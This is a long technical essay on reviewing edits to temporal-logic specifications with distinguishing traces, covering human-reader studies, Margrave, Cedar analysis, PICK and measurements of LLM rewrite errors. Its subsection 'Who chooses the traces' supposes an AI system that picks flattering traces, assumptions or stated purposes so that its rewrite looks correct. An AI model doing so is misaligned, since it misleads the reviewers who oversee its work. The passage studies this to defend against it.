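The verdicts on cycle{ {alarm, stop} } differ if and only if U is changed to W, and those on {alarm} ; cycle{ {reset} } differ if and only if the X is inserted. The verdicts on {alarm} ; cycle{ {stop} }, where the robot moves at the alarm and then waits forever, differ only with both edits.

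Inserting the X alone makes the new version reject {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ {stop} }, but also changing U to W makes it accept the trace again. Inserting the X can therefore produce this difference, but isn't sufficient for it when other edits are made too. A team that reviewed the edits one at a time would find a problem that the finished rewrite doesn't have. If the team then undid the change from U to W, the problem would return.

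Each test takes little compute, since it only evaluates a formula on one trace. But k edits have 2^k combinations, so ten edits need up to 1,024 tests per trace, and some combinations may not form a valid formula. If somebody has rewritten the rule from scratch, there may be no meaningful list of edits. Kautz, in *Model Analyses Based on Semantic Differencing and Automatic Model Repair*, notes that methods of this kind are rare.

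### Telling the trace in words

Some of the people who need to judge a change can't read formulas or timing diagrams. A program can write a description for them from templates. It needs a phrase for each proposition when true and when false, such as "someone presses reset" and "nobody presses reset", and a sentence pattern for each proof rule. For the old-only trace, the result could be:

> At step 0, the alarm sounds and someone presses reset. From step 1 on, the alarm is silent and nobody presses reset. The old rule accepts this trace because a reset comes at the same step as the alarm. Rewrite B rejects the trace because no reset comes at step 1 or later, as the rewrite requires.

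The first two sentences come from the trace and the other two from the proof trees. Templates are predictable, so a team can check each pattern once. They are also repetitive, and a proof with 621 nodes would become many pages of text. The phrases can be wrong too. If "reset" is a signal from a sensor, then "nobody presses reset" may be false when the sensor is broken, and the mistake will appear in every description.

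A language model can write more natural text and leave out what seems unimportant. But it can also add a detail that isn't in the trace, give the wrong reason or generalize too far. For example, "rewrite B ignores the first reset" fits the old-only trace but is false in general. Rewrite B accepts the trace {alarm} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } because of its first and only reset.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) study a related problem, how faithfully models explain their own answers. They call an explanation faithful if the concepts it implies were influential are the ones that actually influenced the answer. To estimate the actual influences, they had another model change one concept in a question at a time, then measured the effect on the answer. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. This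 doesn't give an error rate for descriptions of traces, because a trace's verdicts come from an algorithm, not from the model that writes the description.

That difference makes descriptions of traces easier to check. We can flip a value and evaluate both formulas again, so there is no need to estimate its influence statistically. A team can check several kinds of claim:

- **Values.** Have the model list each fact that it used as a step, a proposition and a value, and compare the list with the trace. If the text says that the robot stopped at step 0, the program will find that the trace doesn't say so.
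- **Verdicts.** Evaluate both formulas on the trace.
- **Reasons.** Compare the reasons given with the causes or with a proof tree. A description that never mentions the reset at step 0 has left out why the old rule accepts.
- **General claims.** Turn words such as "always" and "never" into a formula and search for a trace that refutes it. Checking the displayed trace isn't enough.

The prose can be misleading even when the list of facts is correct, so it's worth testing too. Someone who hasn't seen the trace, or a different model, can try to reconstruct it from the description alone. If the two versions of the specification give different verdicts on the reconstructed trace than on the original, either the description or the reconstruction is wrong. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence that the description is right, because many traces have the same pair of verdicts. For the old-only trace,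 the reconstruction should also have the alarm and the reset at the same step.

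## How well people read specifications and traces

Displays and explanations help only if people understand them, and researchers in formal methods have rarely checked whether they do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Most existing studies test how people read formulas, and only a few look at how people read examples or compare versions.

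### Errors in reading LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist introducing LTL at a research talk make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study used three tasks: deciding whether a formula accepts a given trace, translating LTL into English, and translating English into LTL.

A class of 90 students first wrote and answered translation questions, which helped identify likely errors. Next, 57 students from a later class and 29 researchers with some LTL experience took a survey. Finally, 11 students did the tasks while thinking aloud, to show whether an error was a slip or a misunderstanding of the logic.

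Translating English into LTL was the hardest task, with errors in 47% of answers from both groups of students and 28% from the researchers. Translating LTL into English produced errors in 23% of answers from the group of 57 students, 24% from the group of 11 and 15% from the researchers. Matching traces was easier. The matching errors that Greenman and colleagues could classify came to about 12% of answers from the group of 57, 14% from the group of 11 and 3% from the researchers.

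Here are five of the errors they named, with the number of answers that contained each:

| Error | What people do | Matching (728 answers) | LTL to English (427) | English to LTL (398) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak U | confuse U with W | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| Exclusive U | think φ U ψ requires φ to be false once ψ is true | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Bad State Index | put a requirement at the wrong step | 8 | 24 | 17 |
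| Implicit F | add an F that isn't there, or ignore one that is | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| Implicit G | add a G that isn't there, or ignore one that is | 4 | 22 | 64 |

Weak U is the error that matters for rewrite A, because that rewrite only replaces U with W. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made this error, and so did two of the researchers. A reviewer who makes it reads the old robot rule as if it were rewrite A, so she sees no change. If a tool shows her the trace cycle{ {alarm, stop} } and asks whether the old rule accepts it, she will probably answer yes. A tool should therefore state and explain both verdicts.

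The same thing can happen with rewrite B. When writing formulas, some people assumed that the right-hand side of an if–then statement applies to the next step. Someone who reads the old rule, G(alarm → (stop U reset)), this way already thinks it means rewrite B.

The notation for traces also caused problems. The 57 students read traces written as lines of text, which didn't show that the last step repeats forever, and 13 of their answers showed confusion about the notation. Greenman and colleagues gave the researchers pictures of coloured lights connected by arrows instead. The researchers made fewer errors, but they also knew more LTL, so we can't tell how much the pictures helped.

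### Finite traces and expert readers

A later study used five surveys to collect more than 3,000 answers. In Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, the first three groups below answered questions about LTLf, some of which also asked about LTL. The last two surveys covered only LTL and took place in one embedded systems course, before and after a lecture on it. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

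| Group | Matching traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, from a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied between surveys, so comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows. Matching traces was the easiest of these three tasks for every group, including students who had only read the textbook. This is the best evidence so far for showing people traces, although the questions used simple formulas and only three propositions.

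Another task came closer to comparing two versions of a specification. Participants in the first three groups saw equations such as ¬X(a) = X(¬a), along with whether each one holds in LTL, and had to decide whether it also holds in LTLf. This one doesn't, because the last step of a finite trace has no next step. The students got about 7% of these questions wrong and the researchers 21%. The researchers had 15 minutes at the symposium, though some finished later, and time pressure may explain some of their errors.

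Some people also misjudged how long a trace had to be. Four people described the LTLf formula red ∧ ¬X(blue) by writing that the second state must not be blue, which implies that a second state must exist. The formula also accepts a trace that ends after one red state. Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools could report which trace lengths a formula accepts. This would be useful after a change from strong to weak next, which can alter those lengths.

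### The LTL Tutor

The LTL Tutor is a free website that uses this research to generate exercises. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tutor creates the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The tutor starts with a correct formula and changes it to match a known misconception. For example, G(e → Fh) means "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later". The tutor changes it to e → Fh to match the misconception that the G is implied and doesn't need to be written.

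When a learner picks a wrong formula, the tutor shows a trace that demonstrates why it is wrong, and how its meaning relates to the correct formula's. This is very similar to showing a reviewer a distinguishing trace. The learner can also step through some traces and see which parts of the formula are true at each step. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception in general terms.

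By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions and got 530 (23%) wrong. The most common error was Implicit G, which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. Another 24% came from expecting a formula to be stronger than it is, and 19% from confusing what F, G and U require at different steps. These rates don't measure how well people in general read LTL, because the tutor gives learners more questions on their weak points. They also don't show whether the feedback traces help.

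The tutor is also unlikely to reveal much about whether people confuse U with W. Its published rule for this error turns α U β into (α U β) ∧ Fβ, but α U β already requires β to happen, so the two formulas are equivalent and the rule doesn't produce a wrong answer option.

### Checking a specification against every trace

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the operators of LTL to measured quantities and adds time limits. For example, an STL formula can require a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can use such formulas to check a robot's behaviour.

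The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. Each case showed a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether blue could lose or whether no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specification written as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

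On average, people judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan.

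None of the three formats led to significantly better results, although participants preferred the English text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News that the specifications were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

The follow-up *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Neither form of active learning made a significant difference compared with none, so we can't attribute the higher score to the teaching method.

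Siu and colleagues argue that checking a whole specification is closer to real work than matching many separate traces. But in an equivalence check, the algorithm covers every trace and the person only has to judge the few it returns. This is probably much easier, though the tendency to approve may carry over. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the matching data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people had more trouble with traces that the formula rejects.

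They recommend asking people which of several specifications is valid, rather than whether a single specification is valid. For a distinguishing trace, a tool could display the question "Which version gives the right verdict?" instead of "Is this behaviour acceptable?" They also suggest showing example executions alongside a specification. Both ideas still need testing.

### Reading examples

Aluminum and similar tools rely on the assumption that minimal examples are easier to understand. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested several kinds of output, including minimal examples, on advanced students. Most kinds did not help the students, and some misled them. So minimal examples don't necessarily help people learn more.

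*Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) studied negative examples, which violate the specification. Showing them helped in some settings, but the effect of showing several examples at once was less clear. A distinguishing trace is a positive example of one version and a negative example of the other, so a tool that labels the trace with both versions' verdicts already shows readers a negative example.

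It could also add a similar trace on which the versions agree. For rewrite B, the pair might be:

- {alarm, stop, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, which only the old rule accepts;
- {alarm, stop} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, which both versions accept.

The only difference between the two is that the reset comes one step later. A reader who sees both is less likely to conclude that rewrite B ignores the first reset.

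### Is the shortest trace the easiest to read?

None of these studies varied the length of a trace while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how length affects people's ability to read traces. In *Little Tricky Logic*, every trace had four steps followed by a fifth that repeated forever. In the later surveys, traces either ended or repeated their last step.

This also means that none of the matching questions had a cycle of two or more steps. Half of the 16 shortest distinguishing traces for rewrite B have such a cycle, such as cycle{ {alarm, reset} ; ∅ }. Until somebody tests how well people read these, it seems sensible to choose a trace with a one-step cycle when there is a tie.

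The errors themselves give some reason to prefer the shortest trace. One question in Greenman and colleagues' first study asked people to describe this formula:

G(red → (X¬red ∧ XX red))

Several people answered that the red light blinks forever. That is true only if the light is on at the first or second step, since the formula requires nothing if the light never comes on. The shortest trace that separates the formula from this description is cycle{ ∅ }, which shows the case they overlooked, where the light is always off. Greenman and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, and think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

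An example from the later surveys points the other way. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote

F(red ∧ XG¬red)

This only says that the light has a last step on which it is on, so it may have been on before. The shortest trace that reveals the mistake is

{red} ; {red} ; cycle{ ∅ }

A reader who sees a light stay on for two steps might think it came on only once, and decide that the formula is correct. This is a realistic risk, because some people in the first study read "Blue will turn on" as a change from off to on. The trace {red} ; ∅ ; {red} ; cycle{ ∅ } is one step longer but much clearer. Choosing the shortest trace is a reasonable default, but a tool should let the reviewer ask for another.

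### Reading differences between versions

In *Pre-Study on the Usefulness of Difference Operators for Modeling Languages*, Drave, Kautz and colleagues (2020) asked 18 software engineers and students at RWTH Aachen University about differences between versions. Over two days, the participants filled in a 34-page paper questionnaire about changes to four kinds of diagram.

The questionnaire presented each change in five ways, and participants rated how well each one helped them understand it. This table gives the share who chose one of the top two ratings, "very good" or "good":

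| Presentation | Class diagrams | Activity diagrams | Statecharts | Feature diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list of edits, also marked in the diagrams | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| diff witnesses | 61% | 53% | 28% | 65% |
| edits that would remove the new behaviour | 61% | 67% | 50% | 76% |
| differences after leaving out some model elements | 50% | 39% | 61% | 30% |
| one witness from each class | 50% | 33% | 28% | 53% |

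The list of edits got higher ratings than the witnesses for every kind of diagram, although Drave and colleagues had expected the witnesses to be more helpful. This is some evidence against the idea that people should look at behaviour instead of text.

The study by Drave and colleagues isn't strong evidence against the usefulness of distinguishing traces. Participants gave opinions, but nobody tested whether they understood the changes. In the STL study, people preferred one format but didn't do significantly better with it. The diagrams in Drave and colleagues' study were small enough for a reader to work out the effect of each edit by hand, which they expect to be harder with larger models. They also say that 18 people are too few for meaningful statistics, that most participants had little modelling experience, and that the long questionnaire may have led to random answers.

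The comparison was also biased toward the list of edits, which the paper doesn't discuss. The questionnaire showed only witnesses that the new version allows and the old one forbids. In the feature diagrams, which describe the options for a car, the new version removed the hybrid engine. The list of edits included this change, but no witness of that kind could show it. Participants may therefore have found the edits more helpful partly because they contained more information.

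The low ratings for one witness per class are relevant to the earlier advice to show one trace for each kind of change. But the classes in the questionnaire weren't always informative. For the car, two witnesses belonged to the same class if they had the same number of features, which is little help in understanding what changed. Respondents might have rated one witness per class higher if the classes had been more informative.

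Participants may also have found the witnesses useful alongside the edits, but Drave and colleagues didn't ask about this and recommend that future studies do. For now, the safest design is to show a distinguishing trace next to the edit, not in place of it.

### Choosing between machine-written specifications

The closest test of distinguishing traces comes from PICK, a tool described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, ECOOP 2026). A user describes what she wants, and a language model writes candidate specifications, usually about four. PICK then finds concrete examples on which the candidates disagree. For LTL, these examples are traces.

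The user sees two examples at a time and accepts each one, rejects it, or says she is unsure. Accepting an example is a vote for every candidate that accepts it and against every other. Rejecting an example is a vote against the candidates that accept it, but not a vote for the rest. A candidate drops out after two votes against it and needs at least one vote in favour to win. If no candidate survives, either the language model misunderstood the request or the user's answers were inconsistent.

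Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns for text), access-control policies and LTL, partly by comparing it with direct inspection of the candidates. They report that PICK made people significantly more accurate on regular expressions and access-control policies, and that on LTL it enabled novices to match people with training in the field. The LTL result is weaker evidence that traces work better than formulas, because it compares novices with trained people.

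Early trials with regular expressions also showed that a single judgement can be unreliable. At first, one vote against a candidate eliminated it, and large shares of participants ended up with no candidates. Requiring two votes reduced these shares by an average of 27%. A reviewer can also misread a distinguishing trace, so before rejecting a change because of one trace, a team should ask about a second trace of the same kind.

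PICK's way of choosing pairs of examples would also suit reviews of changes. If one candidate is strictly weaker than the other, PICK shows one example that both accept and one that only the weaker accepts. For rewrite A, the first could be an alarm followed by a reset, and the second an alarm after which the robot waits forever.

Reviewing a change differs from choosing between PICK's candidates, which are all new. A reviewer knows which version is the old one and may trust it for that reason. She may also trust the new version because a colleague wrote it.

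### An experiment on distinguishing traces

No published study seems to have tested whether distinguishing traces help people judge a change to a temporal-logic specification. In 2022, Greenman and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to study how well people understand whether two LTL formulas are equal.

An experiment could give participants a description of what a rule should achieve, the old formula and a rewrite. Half of the rewrites would fit the description and half would not, and some would be equivalent to the old rule. Each participant would belong to one of four groups:

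- The first group sees only the two formulas, with the edit highlighted.
- The second also sees a shortest distinguishing trace, with both verdicts.
- The third sees one trace for each kind of difference, in both directions.
- The fourth sees a trace on which the versions agree, to check whether any trace would help just as much.

For equivalent rewrites, the second and third groups would see a message that no distinguishing trace exists. Everyone would approve or reject each rewrite and rate their confidence. They would then predict both verdicts on traces they haven't seen, which would show whether they understood the change or only formed an opinion about the trace on the screen.

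Rewrite B would be a good test case because its new-only trace alone makes it look like a small relaxation, and only the third group would see both a new-only and an old-only trace. Researchers should report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because people tend to approve.

We can use the STL studies to estimate how many participants are needed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If scores vary as much as they did in Siu and colleagues' experiment, this takes about 63 people per group, or about 250 people for four groups. With the smaller variation in Hurley and colleagues' study, about 36 per group would be enough.

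A second experiment could test the preference for short traces directly. It would use the same difference each time, such as the one in {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }, and vary only the number of quiet steps before the alarm or the length of the cycle.

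## Deciding whether a change was intended

Suppose two people ask for a change to the robot rule. One runs a warehouse that is empty at night and wants to allow the robot to wait indefinitely if nobody resets it. The other finds the rule hard to read and wants a simpler version with the same meaning. Both receive rewrite A, G(alarm → (stop W reset)). Because it allows the indefinite wait, it gives the first person what she asked for but changes the meaning that the second wanted to keep.

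An algorithm that receives only the old and new formulas has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in one of them. The missing information is in the request and in what the reviewer knows about the warehouse, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. A person has to compare the differences that an algorithm can find with the purpose of the rewrite.

### Three stated purposes

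How to use the traces depends on what the author of the rewrite claims to have done:

| Stated purpose | What refutes it | What the reviewer must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| refactoring (new text, same meaning) | any distinguishing trace that can happen | only whether the new text is better |
| tightening (forbid more, allow nothing new) | any new-only trace that can happen | whether the newly forbidden behaviour should be forbidden |
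| change of behaviour | a class of traces that the request doesn't justify | whether the rewrite does everything the request asks for |

A refactoring shouldn't change the verdict on any trace, so neither rewrite is a valid refactoring. Rewrite A changes the verdict on {alarm, stop} ; cycle{ {stop} }, and rewrite B, G(alarm → X(stop U reset)), changes it on {alarm} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ }. The reviewer doesn't need to decide whether these behaviours are good or bad to reject the rewrites as refactorings.

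The author can still reply that the trace can't happen. For rewrite B, this defence needs a strong assumption:

G(alarm → (stop ∧ ¬reset))

The assumption is that whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is already standing still and nobody is pressing reset. By the expansion law, stop U reset is equivalent to reset ∨ (stop ∧ X(stop U reset)). When stop is true and reset is false, this reduces to X(stop U reset), so the two versions agree. A brake wired directly to the siren might justify assuming that the robot is still. Whether anyone is pressing reset depends on people, so somebody who knows the building should confirm that part.

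The same two traces are new-only, so neither rewrite is a tightening. Rewrite B also forbids some behaviour, but a tightening can't allow anything new. Undoing rewrite A, by changing W back to U, would be a tightening, but so would replacing the whole rule with "false", which allows nothing. A reviewer should therefore also look at a tightening's old-only traces, one from each class, before approving it.

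When an edit is meant to change behaviour, the reviewer compares each class of traces with the request. The warehouse manager asked for a robot that may wait forever. In every new-only trace of rewrite A, the robot waits forever after some alarm, and there are no old-only traces, so she can approve the rewrite.

Now suppose an engineer asks for rewrite B because the brakes need one step to work. In every new-only trace, the robot is moving at some alarm and nobody presses reset at that step, which fits the request. But in every old-only trace, someone presses reset at the same step as an alarm, and rewrite B no longer counts it. The engineer didn't ask for that. The reviewer can send the rewrite back with this trace, and the author can repair it:

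G(alarm → (reset ∨ X(stop U reset)))

We can call this rewrite C. By the expansion law, every trace that satisfies the old rule also satisfies rewrite C, so it forbids no new traces. Its new-only traces all contain an alarm at which the robot is moving and nobody presses reset, as the engineer wanted.

Many requests don't cover every class. If the engineer never thought about a reset during the alarm, the reviewer and the author shouldn't guess what she would want, but they can show her the trace and ask.

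### The review record

A team that makes these decisions should write them down, or the next reviewer will have to make them again. A record for rewrite B could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | change of behaviour: the brakes need one step |
| Relation | incomparable |
| New-only trace | {alarm} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } |
| Verdict on it | should be allowed, because the robot may move for one step |
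| Old-only trace | {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } |
| Verdict on it | should stay allowed, because a reset during the alarm must count |
| Coverage | one class in each direction, and no traces outside them |
| Assumptions | none |
| Decision | rejected, replaced by rewrite C |

The record should also name the reviewer, the version of the tool and the code that computes each proposition. For finite traces, it should state whether X is weak or strong.

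Once a person has given a verdict on a trace, the trace can serve as a regression test, which is a stored example with a known right answer that a program checks after every edit. Here are three such tests, assuming that the engineer's request stands and the warehouse manager's doesn't:

| Trace | Right verdict | Old rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {alarm, stop} ; cycle{ {stop} } | reject | rejects | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
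| {alarm, reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } | accept | accepts | accepts | **rejects** | accepts |
| {alarm} ; {reset} ; cycle{ ∅ } | accept | **rejects** | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |

Only rewrite C passes all three. The tests take almost no time, but they cover only three behaviours and don't replace a comparison with the last approved version. A later rewrite that fails a test may still be correct, because the requirement may have changed. But the failure shows that the rewrite reverses an earlier decision, and someone should confirm that this is deliberate.

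A similar format exists for access policies. The command-line tool for Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, can run a file of tests. Each test has an optional name, a request, the relevant data and the expected decision ("allow" or "deny").

### Margrave and the teaching assistants

Practitioners have done this kind of review longest in access control, where a policy specifies who may do what with which data. A policy applies to one request at a time, so comparing two policies is like comparing two rules on a single letter of a trace instead of on the whole trace.

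Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, give the example of a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Their tool, Margrave, compares the old and new policies and lists every kind of request whose outcome differs. It doesn't need a written statement of what the policy should achieve.

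Their main example is a university's policy on grades. Students receive external grades, and faculty members assign and view both internal and external ones. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight requests that the new policy permits and the old one didn't. Four of them involve external grades, which the change shouldn't have affected. After the correction, the only differences concern teaching assistants and internal grades, as intended.

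A later edit lets the families of faculty members take courses. Some of the resulting differences involve people who are also faculty members, which could lead a reviewer to think of two married professors, one of whom could then both receive and assign grades. Fisler and colleagues say that reading such lists of differences closely reveals most of the errors they had found by checking formal properties. But they already knew about the errors, and they didn't test whether administrators would notice them.

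Margrave reports the old and new outcomes together. There are four possible outcomes (permit, deny, no applicable rule, and excluded by an assumption), which make 16 pairs. The tool doesn't treat new permissions as worse than new refusals. Granting access is often the more dangerous change, but a new refusal is just as suspicious when an edit is meant to publish something.

Users can also check properties of a change, such as whether it affects external grades. In temporal logic, we can similarly check that a rewrite affects only traces with an alarm by adding the constraint G¬alarm to the search for distinguishing traces. For rewrites A, B and C, the search finds no such trace, because all versions of the rule accept every trace without an alarm.

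Margrave was already fast enough in 2005. Fisler and colleagues applied it to a policy with 50 yes/no variables from a working web application for managing academic conferences. Converting the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. But the output was hard to use because it consisted of rows of zeros and ones, and they acknowledged that it wasn't ready for end users.

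Later versions produced more readable output. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, a query searches for one request on which two conference policies disagree. The tool returns a scenario in which a person who is both an author and a reviewer wants to read a paper. The paper is assigned to her, but she has a conflict of interest with it. The query covers disagreement in either direction, so the scenario doesn't show which policy permits the request. Spot's `exclusive_word` has the same limitation.

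### Amazon's policy checkers

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit, released in June 2025, that can compare two sets of Cedar policies. For each type of user, action and resource, it reports whether the new policies are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

The announcement works through a refactoring for a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view and comment on their own photos and on public image files. To make it easier to read, someone splits it into three policies:

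- owners may view and comment on their own photos;
- anyone may view and comment on image files;
- nobody may view or comment on private files.

The tool reports "Less Permissive" for both viewing and commenting. In Cedar, a policy that forbids something overrides any that permits it, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the author attaches the exception for private files to the second policy instead, the tool reports "Equivalent". The stated purpose was a refactoring, so the first result was enough to reject the edit. But the tool displays only the relation, without an example request, so the author has to work out what went wrong.

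Other Cedar tools do produce examples. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building policy checks that return either a proof that a property holds or a concrete counterexample. One check tests equivalence, and another tests whether one policy allows everything that another allows. Torlak proves that, if the underlying solver is correct, the checks never miss a real counterexample and never return a false one.

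Part of the work was making sure the counterexamples are possible. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver's raw answer includes a course category that belongs to itself, which Cedar doesn't allow. The framework repairs such answers before showing them. It also ensures that every user, course or category mentioned in the example exists, because otherwise impossible data would violate almost every interesting property.

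A version of these checks now runs in production at Amazon. In a demonstration tool run on eight example applications, the solver took a median of less than 40 milliseconds to answer a query. The tool reported possible mistakes in three of the applications, such as policies that have no effect because another policy already covers them.

The published usage figures are large, but they don't show how often people compare two versions or how often a comparison prevents a mistake. AWS gives about 1.17 million downloads for Cedar as a whole, not for the comparison tool. Torlak reports that Zelkova, an older Amazon checker for a different policy language, runs a billion times a day to answer questions about who has access to what.

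### How often language models change the meaning

Most measurements of language models in this area concern translation from English into LTL, because a researcher can compare the result with a reference formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas, wrote four English versions of each and asked five models to translate them back. They used Spot to test equivalence with the original. These are the success rates without any worked examples in the prompt:

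| Model | New benchmark (5,900 statements) | Older benchmark (42 formulas) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 71% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 67% |

Even the best model therefore failed to reproduce the meaning of about a third of the statements. All the models did worse as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The new benchmark consists of random formulas of up to 80 symbols, so a model will probably do better on rules like the robot rule. But when Bayat and colleagues turned the abstract propositions into coloured regions that a robot has to visit, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 48% of the instructions.

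Some failures may be due to ambiguous English. The basic template for φ U ψ is "φ holds until ψ holds", which leaves open whether ψ has to happen. Rewriting one formula as another avoids this ambiguity, so we can't assume that models would change the meaning as often in that task.

The same experiment provides some evidence about rewriting, although in English. Bayat and colleagues told three models to paraphrase each statement while preserving its exact logical meaning. People then inspected the paraphrases that none of the five tested models had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases.

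A formula can also pass basic checks and still be wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a smaller model on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and robotics. The tool Spot checked whether each formula could be satisfied and whether it ruled anything out. 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58% passed both checks with a different meaning from the reference. Rewrite A would also pass these checks.

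For repair, the most useful measurement is how often a model breaks something that was correct. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B) write specifications for logic puzzles, scheduling and similar constraint problems, and planning tasks. Each model then reviewed and rewrote its own specifications, which broke 1,006 (11.8%) of the 8,559 that had been correct.

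None of these specifications were in temporal logic, and Vaccarino and colleagues didn't use Spot. For planning, they tested whether each specification was equivalent to a reference. The models' reviews broke 254 planning specifications and fixed 159. For the other two kinds, they only checked whether the specification led to the right answer. A rewrite can change a specification's meaning and still give the right answer to one question, so the true rate of changed meanings may be higher than 11.8%.

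They then replaced the model's review with fixed checks, such as whether the specification declares as many objects as the problem mentions. A program kept a rewrite only if it reduced the errors these checks found and met some other conditions. This version broke 1.3% of the correct specifications. It can still miss an omitted constraint, because an incomplete specification often runs without any visible problem.

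An equivalence check is a much stronger filter for refactoring. The model can propose a simpler formula, and the program can reject it and prompt the model again until the new formula is equivalent to the old one. No person has to look at the failed attempts. This check isn't possible for a translation from English because there is no old formula to compare with.

No published study seems to report how often models change the meaning of an LTL formula when asked to simplify it. The nearest measurement is in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026), where models rewrote numerical expressions to make them more accurate and the rewrites went through two equivalence checks. Over 63.2% of the larger models' rewrites that passed the first check also passed the second, compared with under 26.3% for the smaller models. Some of the smaller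 models dropped variables and the parts of the calculation that used them.

### Who chooses the traces

A system that both rewrites a specification and chooses which traces to show can make its work look good. For example, it could show just a new-only trace of rewrite B, which would make the change look like a small relaxation.

The remedy is to let the system supply only the new formula and have a separate program run the search in both directions until it has covered every class. This also protects against a rewrite whose shortest distinguishing trace looks harmless.

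The system could still influence the result in other ways. If it proposes the assumptions about the environment, it can rule out traces that would reveal a change. If it defines the classes, it can put a serious change in the same class as a trivial one. If it writes the statement of purpose after making the change, it can describe whatever it did as intended. The person who asked for the rewrite should therefore state its purpose before the rewrite exists. The team should choose the assumptions and classes, or at least approve them separately.

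A request can also be wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the 6,172 problem descriptions in one part of a public planning benchmark didn't match their reference specifications. When a trace contradicts the request, the reviewer should consider that either the specification or the request could be wrong.

### Approval by habit

A reviewer who sees traces every day may begin to approve them without thinking. The studies of human readers suggest that people tend to accept a specification they are shown, and frequent false alarms would make this worse because reviewers would stop reading the warnings carefully. In one of Vaccarino and colleagues' tests, models reviewing their own work objected to 90.6% of the correct specifications.

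Distinguishing traces should cause fewer false alarms, because each one shows a real difference between the two formulas. A team can reduce the number further by accepting equivalent refactorings automatically and showing one trace per class. A few changes to the review itself might also help:

- ask which verdict is right before revealing which version is the new one;
- require a short reason for each verdict, to go into the record;
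- occasionally include a trace that the team has already judged, and see whether the reviewer gives the same answer.

The third idea would at least make the problem measurable, since a reviewer who approves everything will contradict some earlier decisions. There is not yet good evidence that any of these ideas works for temporal-logic specifications.

### When a proposition changes its meaning

The robot's behaviour can change even when two formulas are equivalent, because the comparison treats "reset" only as a name. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a related problem called "specification-implementation drift". A specification and its code are separate documents, so someone can change the code without revising the specification.

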